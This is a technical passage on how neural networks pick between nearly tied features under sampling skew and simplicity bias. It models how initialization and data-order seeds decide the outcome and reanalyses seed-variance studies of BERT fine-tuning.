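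They then tested statistical skew in neural networks. For one control dataset, they made two copies of each of 30,000 images of handwritten digits, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. For the skewed dataset, they duplicated images until the matching ones outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry unchanged, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from the counts. The networks trained on the skewed data did worse when the cue changed at test time, and so did networks in a similar experiment with small photographs. One control network was also sensitive to the cue, which the theory does not explain.

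These experiments planted a skew of ten to one, far larger than chance would produce. If a cue is unrelated to the label in the population, 2p − 1 in a sample of 1,000 is typically about 0.03. In the linear model, the spurious weight would then settle near 0.03, against an invariant weight of about 7 at t = 1,000. Nagarajan and colleagues also report a naturally occurring skew in an obesity dataset, where use of public transport matched the label on about 47% of examples. The maximum-margin classifier's weight on this feature was less than 1% of the length of its weight vector. Small accidental skews do little harm when the other feature predicts the label perfectly, but when two features are almost equally predictive, a skew of similar size can change which one has the larger weight.

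Nagarajan and colleagues suggest showing the minority examples more often, until the two groups are equally represented. With two nearly tied features, this would remove an accidental lead, but it would also remove a true lead of one point.

Deliberately ordering the data can also offset a skew, but random shuffling does not. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, prove for a small convolutional network that the gradient along the spurious feature is zero if the training set is exactly balanced. Their method starts on a balanced subset and adds the remaining examples gradually, so the network already uses the reliable feature when the skewed data arrive. Across several benchmarks, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 2.8% higher on average than that of the best earlier method. Using such a method requires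 knowing which examples are the exceptions.

### Where the calculation is too simple

The reversal probability assumes that the network learns A and B equally easily. If the weaker feature is easier to learn, the network can rely on it even with unlimited data. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network learning an XOR rule, in which the label depends on a combination of individually uninformative inputs. Earlier work had shown that the rule can be learned from a number of examples only slightly more than proportional to the input dimension. That number is no longer enough when a simple linear cue also correlates with the label.

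Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained networks on fresh examples throughout, which avoids the sampling error of a fixed dataset. One feature always predicted the label, while a simpler one did so only part of the time. Making the simpler feature even simpler, or more strongly correlated with the label, delayed learning of the perfect one. The delay hardly depended on the correlation up to a threshold and then rose sharply, so a one-point sampling error may have almost no effect in one task and a large effect in another. Even an imperfect feature nearly as complex as the perfect one slowed learning, though the network learned the perfect feature with enough training.

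Several theories give an exchange rate between how often a feature is right and how strong its signal is. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, show that a spurious feature's early contribution to the output of a wide two-layer network grows in proportion to

(n_same − n_other)/n · ‖v‖²

Here n_same and n_other are the numbers of examples with that feature in the class it usually accompanies and in the other class, and ‖v‖ is the size of the feature's signal. The counts come from the training sample, so chance variation in sampling affects them directly. Deng and colleagues find that the spurious feature dominates if β_s³(2α̂ − 1) > β_c³, where β_s and β_c are the signal strengths of the spurious and reliable features and α̂ is the share of the sample for which the spurious feature predicts the correct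 label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form with the strengths to the first power, β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The exponent depends on the network and the model of the data. All three results treat the reliable feature as always right, so they are only a rough guide for two imperfect features. For accuracies of 91% and 90%, the factors 2p − 1 are 0.82 and 0.80. The less accurate feature would match the other if its signal were 2.5% stronger under the first-power rule, 1.2% under the squared rule and 0.8% under the cubed rule. A difference in signal strength too small to notice can therefore cancel a one-point lead in accuracy. Yang and colleagues' formula also has an error term that shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows, and in a near tie this term may be larger than the gap between the features.

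Sampling accidents and ease of learning can also combine. A cue with no relation to the label in the population typically has a 2α̂ − 1 of about 0.03 in a sample of 1,000. Under the cubed rule, a chance imbalance of that size is enough for the cue to compete with the reliable feature if the cue's signal is a little more than three times as strong. With 10,000 examples, the signal would have to be about 4.6 times as strong.

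The two-feature calculation also ignores the rest of the input. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, consider d_B irrelevant inputs, each with variance σ². In a sample of n examples, the average product of the label with any one of these inputs is almost never exactly zero. It has variance σ²/n, so the vector of all d_B averages has an expected squared length of d_B·σ²/n. With 3,000 such inputs of unit variance and 10,000 examples, a single input's chance association is about 0.01, but the vector's length is about 0.55. For linear regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that reliance on a spurious feature depends on the strength of regularization and on how much that feature still varies once the reliable one is accounted for. That remaining variation plays a role similar to the disagreement rate.

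To test whether networks use irrelevant inputs, Zhang and Liu froze the weights attached to those inputs at their random starting values. On the hardest part of one synthetic task, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to between 68% and 71% with three optimizers. Removing the same inputs after normal training did not help, so the damage had occurred during training. But freezing also changes how the rest of the network learns, and Zhang and Liu chose learning rates separately for each condition, so the gain does not measure the effect of chance associations alone. In another of their tasks, accuracy on the hardest part stayed near chance when all the distracting inputs were removed.

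## A small model of how initial weights and minibatch noise settle a near tie

Once the training sample is fixed, only the seeds for the starting weights and the data order can make runs differ. A model with a single variable shows how the two combine to settle a near tie, and why the batch size can change which matters more. The model is an illustration that leaves out most of what happens in a real network, but several proved results about stochastic gradient descent have the same form.

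Let x be the network's early lean towards feature A over feature B. It is positive if the network relies more on A and negative if it relies more on B. Suppose that each update changes it as follows:

x_new = x + η(s·x + b + σ·ξ)

Here η is the learning rate and b is A's predictive advantage, the average push towards A from the training examples. The term σ·ξ is the minibatch noise, where ξ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn again for each minibatch, and σ sets the size of the noise. The growth rate s measures how strongly an existing lean reinforces itself.

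A lean can reinforce itself in any network with more than one layer. Suppose a feature reaches the output through two weights in successive layers, u and v, so that its influence is u·v. The gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so the more influence a feature has, the more it gains at each update. If A and B both grow this way at about the same rate, the gap between them grows at that rate too. Once the network fits most of the labels, the gradients shrink and growth stops, and whichever feature leads at that point stays ahead.

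When η is small, many updates together behave like the stochastic differential equation

dx = (s·x + b)dt + √η·σ·dW

Time t is the number of updates multiplied by η, and dW is a random increment with mean 0 and variance dt. The factor √η appears because one update lasts dt = η and adds noise with variance η²σ², which equals ησ²·dt.

### Solving for the winner

Multiplying x by e^(−st) removes the growth term, and integrating from time 0 then gives

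x(t) = e^(st)·[x₀ + (b/s)(1 − e^(−st)) + √η·σ·∫₀ᵗ e^(−su) dW]

As t grows, the bracket settles at x₀ + b/s + Z, where Z is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance

ησ²·∫₀^∞ e^(−2su) du = ησ²/(2s)

The factor e^(st) is always positive, so A wins if x₀ + b/s + Z is positive. The starting weights supply x₀, the training data supply b/s, and the minibatch noise supplies Z. If x₀ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ₀², then

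P(A wins) = Φ((b/s) / √(σ₀² + ησ²/(2s)))

Faster growth makes the outcome more random, because raising s shrinks b/s in proportion to 1/s, while the typical size of Z shrinks only in proportion to 1/√s and x₀ does not change.

In this model, data order has most of its effect early in training. By time t, the noise has contributed a share 1 − e^(−2st) of its final variance. With s = 1 and η = 0.01, half of that variance arrives within 35 updates and 90% within 115, whereas a lean of 0.01 needs about 460 updates to grow to 1. The outcome is therefore mostly settled long before a preference is visible in the network's answers. Runs branched from one checkpoint at update 115, each with a new data order, would show only a tenth of the original order variance.

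### How the balance shifts with batch size

With s = 1, σ₀ = 0.01, η = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and b = 0.01, the starting weights contribute a variance of 0.0001 and minibatch noise contributes 0.01 × 0.04 / 2 = 0.0002, so data order accounts for two thirds of the variance. A wins with probability Φ(0.01/0.0173), which is about 0.72. Making the batch 16 times larger divides σ² by 16.

| Setting | Variance from starting weights | Variance from order | Share from starting weights | P(A wins) |
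|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 33% | 0.72 |
| Batch 16 times larger | 0.0001 | 0.0000125 | 89% | 0.83 |
| Batch and learning rate both 16 times larger | 0.0001 | about 0.0002 | about 33% | about 0.72 |
| Every run starts at x₀ = 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0% | 0.76 |

Changing one setting can thus shift the same network, trained on the same data, from mostly order-driven to mostly initialization-driven. Practitioners often raise the learning rate along with the batch size, and in this model that restores the balance. Even without minibatch noise, P(A wins) could not exceed Φ(1), about 0.84, because the starting weights would still vary.

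The last row resembles fine-tuning without adding new weights, except that the inherited x₀ may be nonzero in fine-tuning. A large x₀ can determine the choice regardless of data order.

### Why an additive lean produces an interaction

In this model, the effects of the starting weights and the noise add, so a crossed design that measured the lean itself would find no interaction. Experimenters usually record only which feature won, and this creates the interaction of one third mentioned earlier.

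To derive it, suppose that b = 0 and that x₀ and Z have equal variances. Let Y be 1 if A wins and −1 if B wins. Y averages 0 and its square is always 1, so its total variance is 1. For a given x₀, the share of orders under which A wins is Φ(x₀/σ₀), and the average of Y over all orders is therefore

2Φ(x₀/σ₀) − 1

Applying Φ to a standard normal variable gives a uniform variable between 0 and 1, so the average above is uniform between −1 and 1. Its variance, which is the main effect of initialization, is exactly 1/3. Exchanging the roles of x₀ and Z gives 1/3 for data order as well. The remaining 1/3 is interaction, which arises because changing the order has a large effect when x₀ is near zero and almost none when x₀ is far from zero.

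For unequal variances, let ρ be the share of the lean's variance that comes from one source. Its main effect on Y is then (2/π)·arcsin(ρ). With b still at 0, this gives:

| Starting weights' share of the lean | Main effect of initialization | Main effect of order | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 22% | 46% | 32% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 8/9 | 70% | 7% | 23% |

In the equal case, varying only the order or only the initialization produces two thirds of the total variance on average. Two runs that share their starting weights agree two thirds of the time, while unrelated runs agree half the time. A measured interaction of up to a third of the total variance is therefore not evidence that certain starting weights suit certain orders. Scoring each run by the share of conflicting inputs that it sorts by A reduces this interaction, provided the runs do not all end at 0% or 100%.

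### Why reordering the same examples matters at all

The model draws new noise at every update, whereas real training presents the same examples again in each epoch. Take two minibatches, 1 and 2, with gradients g₁ and g₂ at the current weights w. Their Hessians H₁ and H₂, the matrices of second derivatives, describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. Training on minibatch 1 moves the weights to w − ηg₁, where the gradient of minibatch 2 is approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁. After both updates the weights are

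w − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁

The opposite order gives w − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₁g₂. The swap therefore changes the weights by

η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

The terms in η are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the much smaller terms in η². In the lean model, the same calculation gives η²sσ(ξ₁ − ξ₂). The first minibatch counts slightly more because its effect on the lean has longer to grow. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, the sign is reversed because the curvature pulls the weights back and shrinks the effect of older updates, so the later minibatch counts more.

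With the numbers above, η²sσ is 0.00002, a hundredth of the push ησ = 0.002 from one minibatch. A full shuffle consists of many such swaps, but much of the noise still cancels because the noise terms over a full epoch have the same total in any order. That total is part of b, as sampling error. The order affects the lean only because early and late minibatches have different weights e^(−su).

Consider an epoch of K updates, which lasts T = ηK. Once the fixed total is removed, the order noise of the first epoch has variance

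ησ²·[∫₀ᵀ e^(−2su) du − (1/T)(∫₀ᵀ e^(−su) du)²]

Each later epoch, with its own shuffle, contributes e^(−2sT) times as much as the one before. Adding them up gives

Var(Z) = (ησ²/(2s))·(1 − tanh(c)/c), with c = sηK/2

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For small c the last factor is about c²/3. Keeping s, η, σ and σ₀ as before, and changing only the size of the dataset and so the number of updates per epoch:

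| Updates per epoch | Share of the noise variance that survives | Order's share of the lean's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 8% | 13% |
| 250 | 32% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 66% |

On a small dataset, the network trains for several epochs before its lean settles, so most of the order noise cancels and the starting weights have more influence on the outcome. On a large dataset, the lean settles within the first epoch and almost none of the noise cancels. Reusing one shuffle in every epoch leaves 1/tanh(c) times as much noise as reshuffling, because each epoch repeats the same imbalance. At 100 updates per epoch, that is about twice as much.

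### What theorists have proved

Theorists have proved results of this kind for models simple enough to analyse. Most of these results are for online stochastic gradient descent, in which every update uses fresh examples. The noise comes from which examples are drawn, because there is no fixed dataset to reorder.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies a learner that must find one hidden direction in N dimensions. The overlap m between its weights and that direction, a number between −1 and 1, is only about 1/√N at a random start. How fast m grows depends on the "information exponent" k, the order of the first nonzero derivative of the expected loss at m = 0. For k = 1, the data push m at a constant rate, like the term b, and about N examples are enough. For k = 2, the push is proportional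 to m, like s·x, and the learner needs about N·log N examples. For k of 3 or more, the push is proportional to m^(k−1), which is far weaker near the start, and the learner needs about N^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. When k is at least 2, the learner uses nearly all the data to reach a noticeable overlap.

The closest match to the lean equation comes from Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*. In one of their examples, the learner sees noisy matrices that all contain the same hidden direction v with strength λ. They multiply the overlap by the square root of the dimension and prove that, from a random start, it follows

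dm = 4(λ − 1)·m·dt + 2√2·dB, with m₀ normal and of variance 1

where dB plays the part of dW. This is the lean equation with s = 4(λ − 1) and b = 0. The noise therefore adds a variance of 1/(λ − 1) to the starting variance of 1. At λ = 1.2 the noise supplies 83% of the total, at λ = 2 the two are equal, and at λ = 5 the starting weights supply 80%. Below λ = 1 the growth rate is negative and the overlap keeps returning to zero. The learner is choosing between v and −v, an exact tie whose two outcomes fit the data equally well. The theorem covers the phase in which the overlap is still tiny. Ben Arous and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that for λ above 1 the runs go on to one of the two solutions.

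That result uses a learning rate proportional to 1/N, where N is the dimension. If the learning rate shrinks faster than that as N grows, the noise term disappears and only the starting weights matter. The learning rate can also change the growth rate, which the lean model ignores. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, works out this effect for phase retrieval, in which a learner recovers a hidden direction from squared measurements. With exact measurements and a learning rate of c/N, his equations imply that the starting weights supply almost all the variance when c is tiny, about 63% at c = 0.05, and about 29% at the largest stable value, c ≈ 0.09. If the measurements are noisy enough, a large learning rate can make the growth rate negative. For information exponents of 3 or more, Rangriz proves that the drift always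 pulls the overlap back towards zero.

None of these learners has two different features to choose from. Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA*, study several hidden directions of different strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and equally many weight vectors to find them. The data are noisy arrays with p indices, so p = 2 means matrices. For p of 3 or more, the outcome depends on the scores

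λᵢ·λⱼ·mᵢⱼ^(p−2)

where mᵢⱼ is the starting overlap between direction i and weight vector j. The pair with the highest score grows first and suppresses every overlap that shares its direction or its weight vector. The highest-scoring remaining pair then grows, and so on. This happens with probability approaching 1 as the dimension grows, so at the small learning rates in the theorem the starting weights settle which vector learns which direction before any data arrive.

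A network can learn a weaker direction before a stronger one. For p = 3, Ben Arous and colleagues give a sufficient condition for learning the directions in order of strength with 90% probability, which is that each must be about 145 times as strong as the next. This is probably far stricter than necessary, since one simulation with strengths 3 and 1 kept the order, though another with strengths 3, 2 and 1 did not. *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024) finds the same selection rule for training that follows the gradient of one fixed dataset, where there is no data order.

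Matrices (p = 2) behave differently because the starting overlap drops out of the score. If the strengths differ by any fixed ratio, each direction goes to its own weight vector with probability approaching 1. If the strengths are equal, the learner finds the space spanned by the directions without separating them. The near tie is the case in between, where the gap between the strengths may shrink as the dimension grows. Ben Arous and colleagues leave this case to future work.

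As a rough calculation, suppose two overlaps start near 1/√N and grow as e^(s₁t) and e^(s₂t), with s₁ the larger. The faster one becomes large after a time of about ln(N)/(2s₁), during which the ratio between them grows by a factor of N^((1 − s₂/s₁)/2). With a million dimensions and s₂ half of s₁, that factor is about 32. If s₂ is only 1% lower than s₁, the factor is 1.07, and the typical random difference between the two starting overlaps easily outweighs it.

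The shortcut-learning result of Deng and colleagues follows the p = 3 pattern. In their two-layer network, the overlap x between a filter and a feature grows by

x_new = x + ηA·x²

where A combines the strength of the feature's signal with how often it agrees with the label. In continuous time the solution is x₀/(1 − A·x₀·t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(A·x₀), so the feature with the larger product A·x₀ grows first. Deng and colleagues treat features with very different values of A, for which the start hardly matters, and they train on the whole dataset at every step, so order plays no part. In a near tie the start does matter. Suppose that A's coefficient is 2.5% larger, as it would be for accuracies of 91% and 90% with equal signals. With 100 filters, the largest starting overlap with a given feature varies by about 17% from one initialization to the next, and on this rule alone the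 better feature would win in only about 55% of runs.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, the 2026 XOR analysis, covers the opposite extreme, in which one feature has an overwhelming head start. Early in training, the weight w on the spurious feature grows at each update by about

η(|w| + θ)

where θ is the scale of the initial weights. This is the lean equation with s = 1 and b = θ, up to constant factors. Each starting weight is random with a size of only about θ/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so the constant push exceeds the initial scatter by a factor of about √d. The constant push on the true XOR signal is smaller by about the same factor. Some neurons start with the wrong sign on the spurious input, but the push reverses them within a very short first phase. The theorem accordingly finds the same winner for almost every seed: with probability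 approaching 1, the network gets nearly all of the majority examples right and nearly all of the exceptions wrong. It assumes that exceptions become rarer as d grows and that minibatches are very large, which keeps the noise small.

### Which assumptions fail in large networks

The lean model describes a network with one number, but large networks can learn both features in different parts of the network. Qiu and colleagues found that two-layer networks formed separate groups of neurons for the spurious and the reliable feature. When both features had a layered structure, in which simpler parts help with harder ones, the network learned them at the same time. The final preference then depends on how the output layer weights the two groups, and one feature can get stronger without weakening the other.

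Width also changes how much the starting weights matter. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find the few inputs whose product determines the label, with 50 runs for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks succeeded with fewer examples because they had more chances for a neuron to start in a favourable position. Similarly, in a 2022 paper by Ben Arous and colleagues, a two-layer network for a noisy XOR task reached a poor classifier from 29 out of 32 random starts on average, but that probability fell to zero as the width grew. A wide network is likely to contain well-placed neurons for both A and B, which should shrink the variance of x₀, although the calculation for Deng and colleagues' filters suggests a slow decrease.

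In the lean model an early lead is permanent, but the XOR analysis shows that it can be reversed. In its simulations, the XOR signal overtook the spurious feature later in training when exceptions made up a large enough share of the data, though the network never fully lost the spurious feature. The analysis also derives the time of this crossing for an idealized single neuron. If 10% of the examples are exceptions and the learning rate is 0.05, a starting signal ten times smaller delays the crossing by about 116 updates. Different starting weights therefore change when the XOR signal takes the lead, and a researcher who stops training at a fixed time could mistake this difference in timing for a difference in which feature ends up dominant.

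The model also assumes that a given order gives every network the same push Z. That is plausible if the early minibatches happen to contain many examples on which only A is right. Other gradient noise depends on the network's current weights, so the same order could push one network towards A and another towards B. If Z were entirely specific to each pairing of initialization and order, then with b = 0 and equal variances the main effect of order would be zero and the interaction would rise from one third to two thirds. The grid that Dufour and colleagues trained looks more like this case, since an order's result with one initialization hardly predicted its result with another.

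Developers often begin training with a very small learning rate and raise it over the first updates. This reduces the noise when it would matter most, which gives the starting weights more influence. Many also use optimizers that rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so neither s nor σ is constant. The lean model also amplifies a small difference only along the direction between A and B, whereas training instability in real networks can amplify differences in many directions at once.

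## Fine-tuning BERT with every pairing of two seeds

A fine-tuned classifier inherits almost all its weights from pretraining, so data order might seem bound to matter more than initialization. Dodge and colleagues measured both in 2020 by fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times in a crossed design. They used BERT-large and drew the 2,048 weights of its new output layer from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. The four tasks come from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests:

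| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Validation examples | Initializations × orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | whether two sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 409 | 25 × 25 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | 277 | 25 × 25 |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,600 | 1,043 | 25 × 25 |
| SST | whether a film review is positive | 67,000 | 873 | 15 × 15 |

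Every run lasted three epochs with minibatches of 16. The score is accuracy for RTE and SST, the average of accuracy and F1 for MRPC, and the Matthews correlation for CoLA. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

The best RTE run scored 77.3%, against 70.0% in earlier work with the same model and training procedure. On the three smaller tasks, some other runs did no better than always predicting the most common label.

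### How much each seed explains

For each initialization, Dodge and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the scores across all data orders, then averaged these standard deviations over the initializations. They did the same with the roles reversed. The first three rows below are from their paper, and the last three were calculated here by squaring its rounded numbers.

| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
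|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, initialization fixed | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Standard deviation, order fixed | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |
| Standard deviation, all runs | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |
| Fall in variance from fixing the initialization | 10% | 9% | 21% | 0% |
| Fall in variance from fixing the order | 6% | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| Variance left for interaction and residual | 84% | 86% | 68% | 73% |

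Fixing either seed barely reduces the spread, so most of the variation on every task depends on the particular pairing of seeds or on something neither seed controls. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two sources contribute comparably to the variance, and later work often repeats this. For example, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) cites it in support of a similar finding about out-of-distribution behaviour. But the first two rows would be close even if neither seed had any main effect, because both contain all of the interaction and the residual.

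The falls in variance probably also overstate the main effects. An average of standard deviations is lower than the square root of the average variance, and the gap is large when a few extreme runs produce most of the spread, as is probably the case for CoLA. If 3% of CoLA runs scored 0 and the rest scored about 0.6, the overall standard deviation would be about 0.10, as observed. Nearly half the initializations would then have no failed run among their 25 by chance, and the average standard deviation at a fixed initialization would be about 0.08. CoLA's falls of 21% and 12% could therefore arise without any main effect. Failures were more frequent on MRPC and RTE, so this distortion is smaller there. But if the standard deviations were calculated by dividing by the number of runs instead of one less, about 4 points of each fall on a 25-by-25 grid would appear even without a main effect,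 and data order would explain very little on those two tasks.

Rounding matters most on SST, where the standard deviation of 0.0028 amounts to fewer than three of the 873 validation examples. Order still clearly has more influence than initialization on this task. Allowing for rounding, fixing the order lowers the variance by between 21% and 32%, while fixing the initialization changes it by at most 7% in either direction.

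Dodge and colleagues suggest that data order may account for a larger share of the variation on a larger dataset because there is more data to order and there are more updates to move the model away from its starting weights. The lean model of the previous section also gives order a larger share on SST, because less of the order noise cancels with SST's 4,200 or so updates per epoch than with RTE's 156 or so. One large task is weak evidence for either explanation, especially since SST is also the only task with no failed runs.

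### What the leftover variance could be

With only one run per pairing, the grid can't show how much of the leftover variance is residual noise from sources other than the two seeds. Dodge and colleagues report a dropout rate of 0.1 and name the GPUs they used, but they don't mention a seed for dropout. If neither of the two seeds controlled dropout, each run had its own dropout noise, which added to the residual along with any rounding differences from the hardware.

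Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) closed part of this gap in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned BERT on RTE with every pairing of 10 initializations and 10 data orders, using one random number generator for the new weights and another for both order and dropout. The standard deviation was again about the same whether the initialization was fixed or the order and dropout were. Dropout therefore isn't needed to explain why the two standard deviations are close, but this grid also has only one run per pairing.

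In the lean model, sorting runs into two outcomes produced an interaction that accounted for up to a third of the variance. On RTE, interaction and residual together account for 86%. The rest of that 86% could come from unseeded dropout, from early minibatches that help one output layer and harm another, or from training instability.

### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues also claim that some initializations and some data orders are consistently better than others. For each task, they tested whether the runs with the best initialization, by average score, have the same mean as the runs with the worst. They did the same for data orders. All eight p-values are below 0.05.

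Picking out the best and worst seeds and then comparing them makes small p-values easy to get. Even if all 25 seeds were equally good, the highest and lowest averages would typically lie about 3.9 standard errors apart. The difference between two averages has a standard error √2 times that of a single average, so the test statistic would typically be 3.9/1.41, or about 2.8. That gives a p-value of about 0.005, or 0.008 after allowing for a standard deviation estimated from 50 runs. Once the selection is accounted for, significance at the 5% level requires a p-value of roughly 0.0003 or less with 25 seeds, and roughly 0.001 or less with 15.

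| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst initialization | 0.000002 | 0.00028 | 0.0070 | 0.033 |
| Best against worst data order | 0.0083 | 0.0032 | 0.011 | 0.000013 |
| Approximate p-value needed | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

Initialization passes the threshold easily on MRPC and narrowly on RTE. Data order passes on SST but not on the three small tasks. The lowest of its p-values on those tasks is 0.0032, on RTE, and by chance alone the lowest would be smaller than that roughly one time in four. The thresholds assume normally distributed scores, which the small tasks do not have, so the RTE result for initialization could fall on either side. Comparing all 25 averages at once would be a better test than comparing two hand-picked ones, and anyone can run it because Dodge and colleagues released the scores of all their runs.

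Their best evidence for good initializations comes from comparing tasks. All four tasks have two classes, so a given seed produces the same initial output layer for each. Initialization seed 12 ranked first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. If the rankings were random, at least one of the 15 seeds used on every task would do this well or better, measured by the product of its four ranks, in about one experiment in 400. They picked out the pattern after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Still, a small main effect of the output layer's 2,048 initial weights looks real, though no one has explained what makes seed 12 good.

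### Runs that learn nothing

Much of the spread on the small tasks comes from failed runs. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, count a run as failed if it ends no more accurate than always naming the most frequent label. In their failed RTE runs, the training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives both answers equal probability. Such a run has not fitted even its training examples, and it has not chosen between nearly tied features because it uses neither.

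Earlier researchers had two main explanations for why fine-tuning sometimes fails. One was that fine-tuning destroys what the model learned in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues replaced the top layers of failed models with the pretrained ones, and found that resetting about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to restore the model's ability to fill in missing words. Successful models also forgot something in the same layers, but much less. Since the failed models had not learned the new task at all, the forgetting looks like a result of the failure.

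The other explanation was that the datasets are too small. Mosbach and colleagues cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI (a question-answering task) to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned with 25 seeds. Many more runs failed when they trained for three epochs on the reduced data. When they trained for as many updates as on the full data, no runs failed on MRPC or QNLI and one failed on CoLA. The number of examples therefore mattered mainly because it sets the number of updates.

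They trace the failures to the early updates. In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers shrink almost to nothing and stay there, so only the top of the network keeps learning. In a successful run, these gradients are also small for about 70 updates but then grow, and by the end they are nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run. The failed run settles in a region of high loss, and a barrier of even higher loss separates it from the region of low loss.

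A detail of the optimizer makes this more likely. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average m of the gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each weight by about α·m/√v, where α is the learning rate. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. The original algorithm corrects for this, which amounts to multiplying the step at update t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

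The version of Adam released with BERT omits bias correction, and Zhang and colleagues list the 2,100-run study among those that used this version. The correction multiplies the step size by 0.15 at update 10, 0.31 at update 100, and 0.61 at update 468, the last update in three epochs on RTE with minibatches of 16. Without it, the steps are about 6.5 times too large at update 10 and still 1.6 times too large at the end. In the lean model, a higher early learning rate adds minibatch noise when noise has the most effect, which may be why the seeds determine which runs fail.

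On RTE, Zhang and colleagues found that 24 of 50 runs without the correction scored below 55%, close to chance. The correction greatly reduced the spread on all four small tasks they tested. It made no difference on MNLI, which has 392,000 training examples, because the factor is close to 1 for most of such a long run.

### How much of the spread the fixes remove

Mosbach and colleagues recommend the corrected optimizer, a small learning rate and 20 epochs instead of three. The table compares the standard recipe with theirs over 25 seeds, with scores multiplied by 100. The last column is 1 minus the squared ratio of the two standard deviations.

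| Task | Standard recipe: mean ± standard deviation | Their recipe: mean ± standard deviation | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 64% |
| MRPC | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 96% |
| CoLA | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 | more than 99% |

The RTE figure understates the improvement. Under the standard recipe, the average RTE run scored below the 53% that comes from always predicting the most frequent label, so most runs had failed and clustered at about the same score.

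Zhang and colleagues obtained similar stability in three epochs with the corrected optimizer alone, at 69.5 ± 2.5 on RTE and 90.8 ± 1.3 on MRPC. When they replaced the pretrained weights in BERT's top layers with random values, the spread usually shrank, from 2.5 to 1.6 on RTE, from 1.3 to 0.8 on MRPC, and from 4.2 to 0.6 on a 1,000-example version of MNLI. A model with millions of random starting weights was more consistent than one with only a few thousand. The number of random weights is therefore a poor guide to the effect of initialization, which depends on how easily training can recover from a bad start.

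The corrected optimizer did not stabilize every model. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with longer pretraining, still varied by 12.1 points on RTE until Zhang and colleagues re-randomized its top layers. ELECTRA, another successor, varied by about 20 points on CoLA with or without that change.

Without failures, runs still differ in how well they generalize. Mosbach and colleagues found clear differences in validation accuracy among models that had reached almost the same training loss. Part of such a difference is luck on a small validation set, and Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to estimate that part. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. If runs made their errors independently from one example to the next, the error rate on n examples would have a variance of

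(1/n²)·Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Any variance beyond what the test set's limited size would produce, after a small correction, reflects real differences between models that would remain on an unlimited test set. Jordan fine-tuned each size of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC. For BERT-base, the smaller model, the test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the real differences had a standard deviation of only 0.21. The 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set beat the average on the test set by 0.09 points. For BERT-large, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real, and Jordan attributes it to instability. Picking the best of several seeds is therefore worthwhile for BERT-large but nearly useless for BERT-base.

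### Adapters in large language models

Researchers now often fine-tune much larger models with LoRA adapters, where the initialization seed sets the adapter's starting weights instead of those of a new output layer. This seed should be easy to separate from the data-order seed, but no published study seems to cross the two. The closest recent grid, by Yang and Park, crosses pretraining seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* observes that even simple comparisons over several seeds are rare for large models because of their cost.

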